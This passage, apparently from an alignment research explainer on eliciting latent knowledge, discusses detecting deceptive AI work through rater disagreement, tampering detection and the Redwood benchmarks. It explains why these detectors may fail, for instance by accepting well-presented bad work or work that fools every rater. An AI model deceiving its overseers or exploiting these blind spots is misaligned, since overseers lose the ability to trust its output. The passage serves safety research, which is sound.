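The top and bottom rows are the same because people often disagree about honest work. Suppose three raters judge each piece of work, and each independently rejects good work 10 per cent of the time. They will disagree about 27 per cent of good work. If an AI produces 1,000 good pieces and 100 deceptive ones, and each rater falls for a deceptive piece half the time, the raters will disagree about 270 good pieces and 75 deceptive ones. More than three-quarters of the disagreements are about good work, so an evidence probe trained on them might mostly learn to recognise controversial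 work.

Raters can also share a weakness. A misleading chart may fool all of them or none, so a failed attempt at deception might produce three rejections and no contradiction.

The other hoped-for feature is that honest measurements agree for a different reason than fake ones. A camera and a pressure plate can agree because both respond to the diamond. Two raters who read the same report agree because of the report, even if it is inaccurate. If a detector looked for the last cause their ratings share, as ARC proposed for physical sensors, it would find the report or the impression the report makes on the raters. That cause would be the same for good work and for well-presented bad work, so the detector would accept both.

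Overseers could reduce this problem by giving raters separate evidence. One could run the software while another reads the server logs and a third talks to customers. The quality of the work would be almost the only thing influencing all three ratings, and an AI would have to deceive each rater in a different way. The proposal in the reply to Daniels has a similar advantage, because contradictions can appear among the predicted observations as well as among people's opinions. The person still has to notice them, perhaps among thousands of predictions.

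AI assistants could help with this, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they can always teach people what a predictor knows. A predictor may learn things in training with much less compute than assistants would need to explain them to people. For example, a future protein model might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed by a model that could also explain why. Tampering detection demands less of the overseers, since they have to understand only the outcome and not the plan. But if even the signs of tampering depend on knowledge that nobody can explain to them, they have to rely on the detector alone.

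### Knowledge that nobody has

ELK matters most when an AI knows something that no person does. The four Redwood datasets don't contain such knowledge, because the researchers needed an answer key to score the detectors. Every answer in that key came from running a program, from a published solution or from GPT-4.

This approach is a form of sandwiching, in which researchers withhold better supervision while they train a system, then use that supervision to check the results. It is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can recover an answer that its training data didn't contain. Evidence probing's success on the vault is evidence that a detector can do this.

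A high score on the Redwood benchmark isn't evidence that a detector can report something people couldn't have worked out. A careful programmer could read a vault program and find the diamond, and a careful reader could spot the forged bank website in a story. A detector that learned to output what an extremely thorough person would conclude could therefore get a perfect score on both tasks. The benchmark can't distinguish this detector from one that reports the model's latent knowledge, even though the first would fail on a trick beyond human understanding.

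The stories are particularly weak evidence on this point because their answer key consists of GPT-4's predictions, which may reflect what people would believe.

Other experiments don't fill the gap, since anomaly detectors have given uneven results on models that researchers trained specifically to test them.

Researchers could make the test harder and still be able to check the answers. They could write vault programs so long and tangled that no person could predict what happens to the diamond, then run them to find out. For an AI that predicts the properties of new proteins, they could check the answers with laboratory experiments. In both cases, the model would have information that people didn't have when they ran the detector. The detector would have to recover that information using only easy examples and measurements that might be fake.
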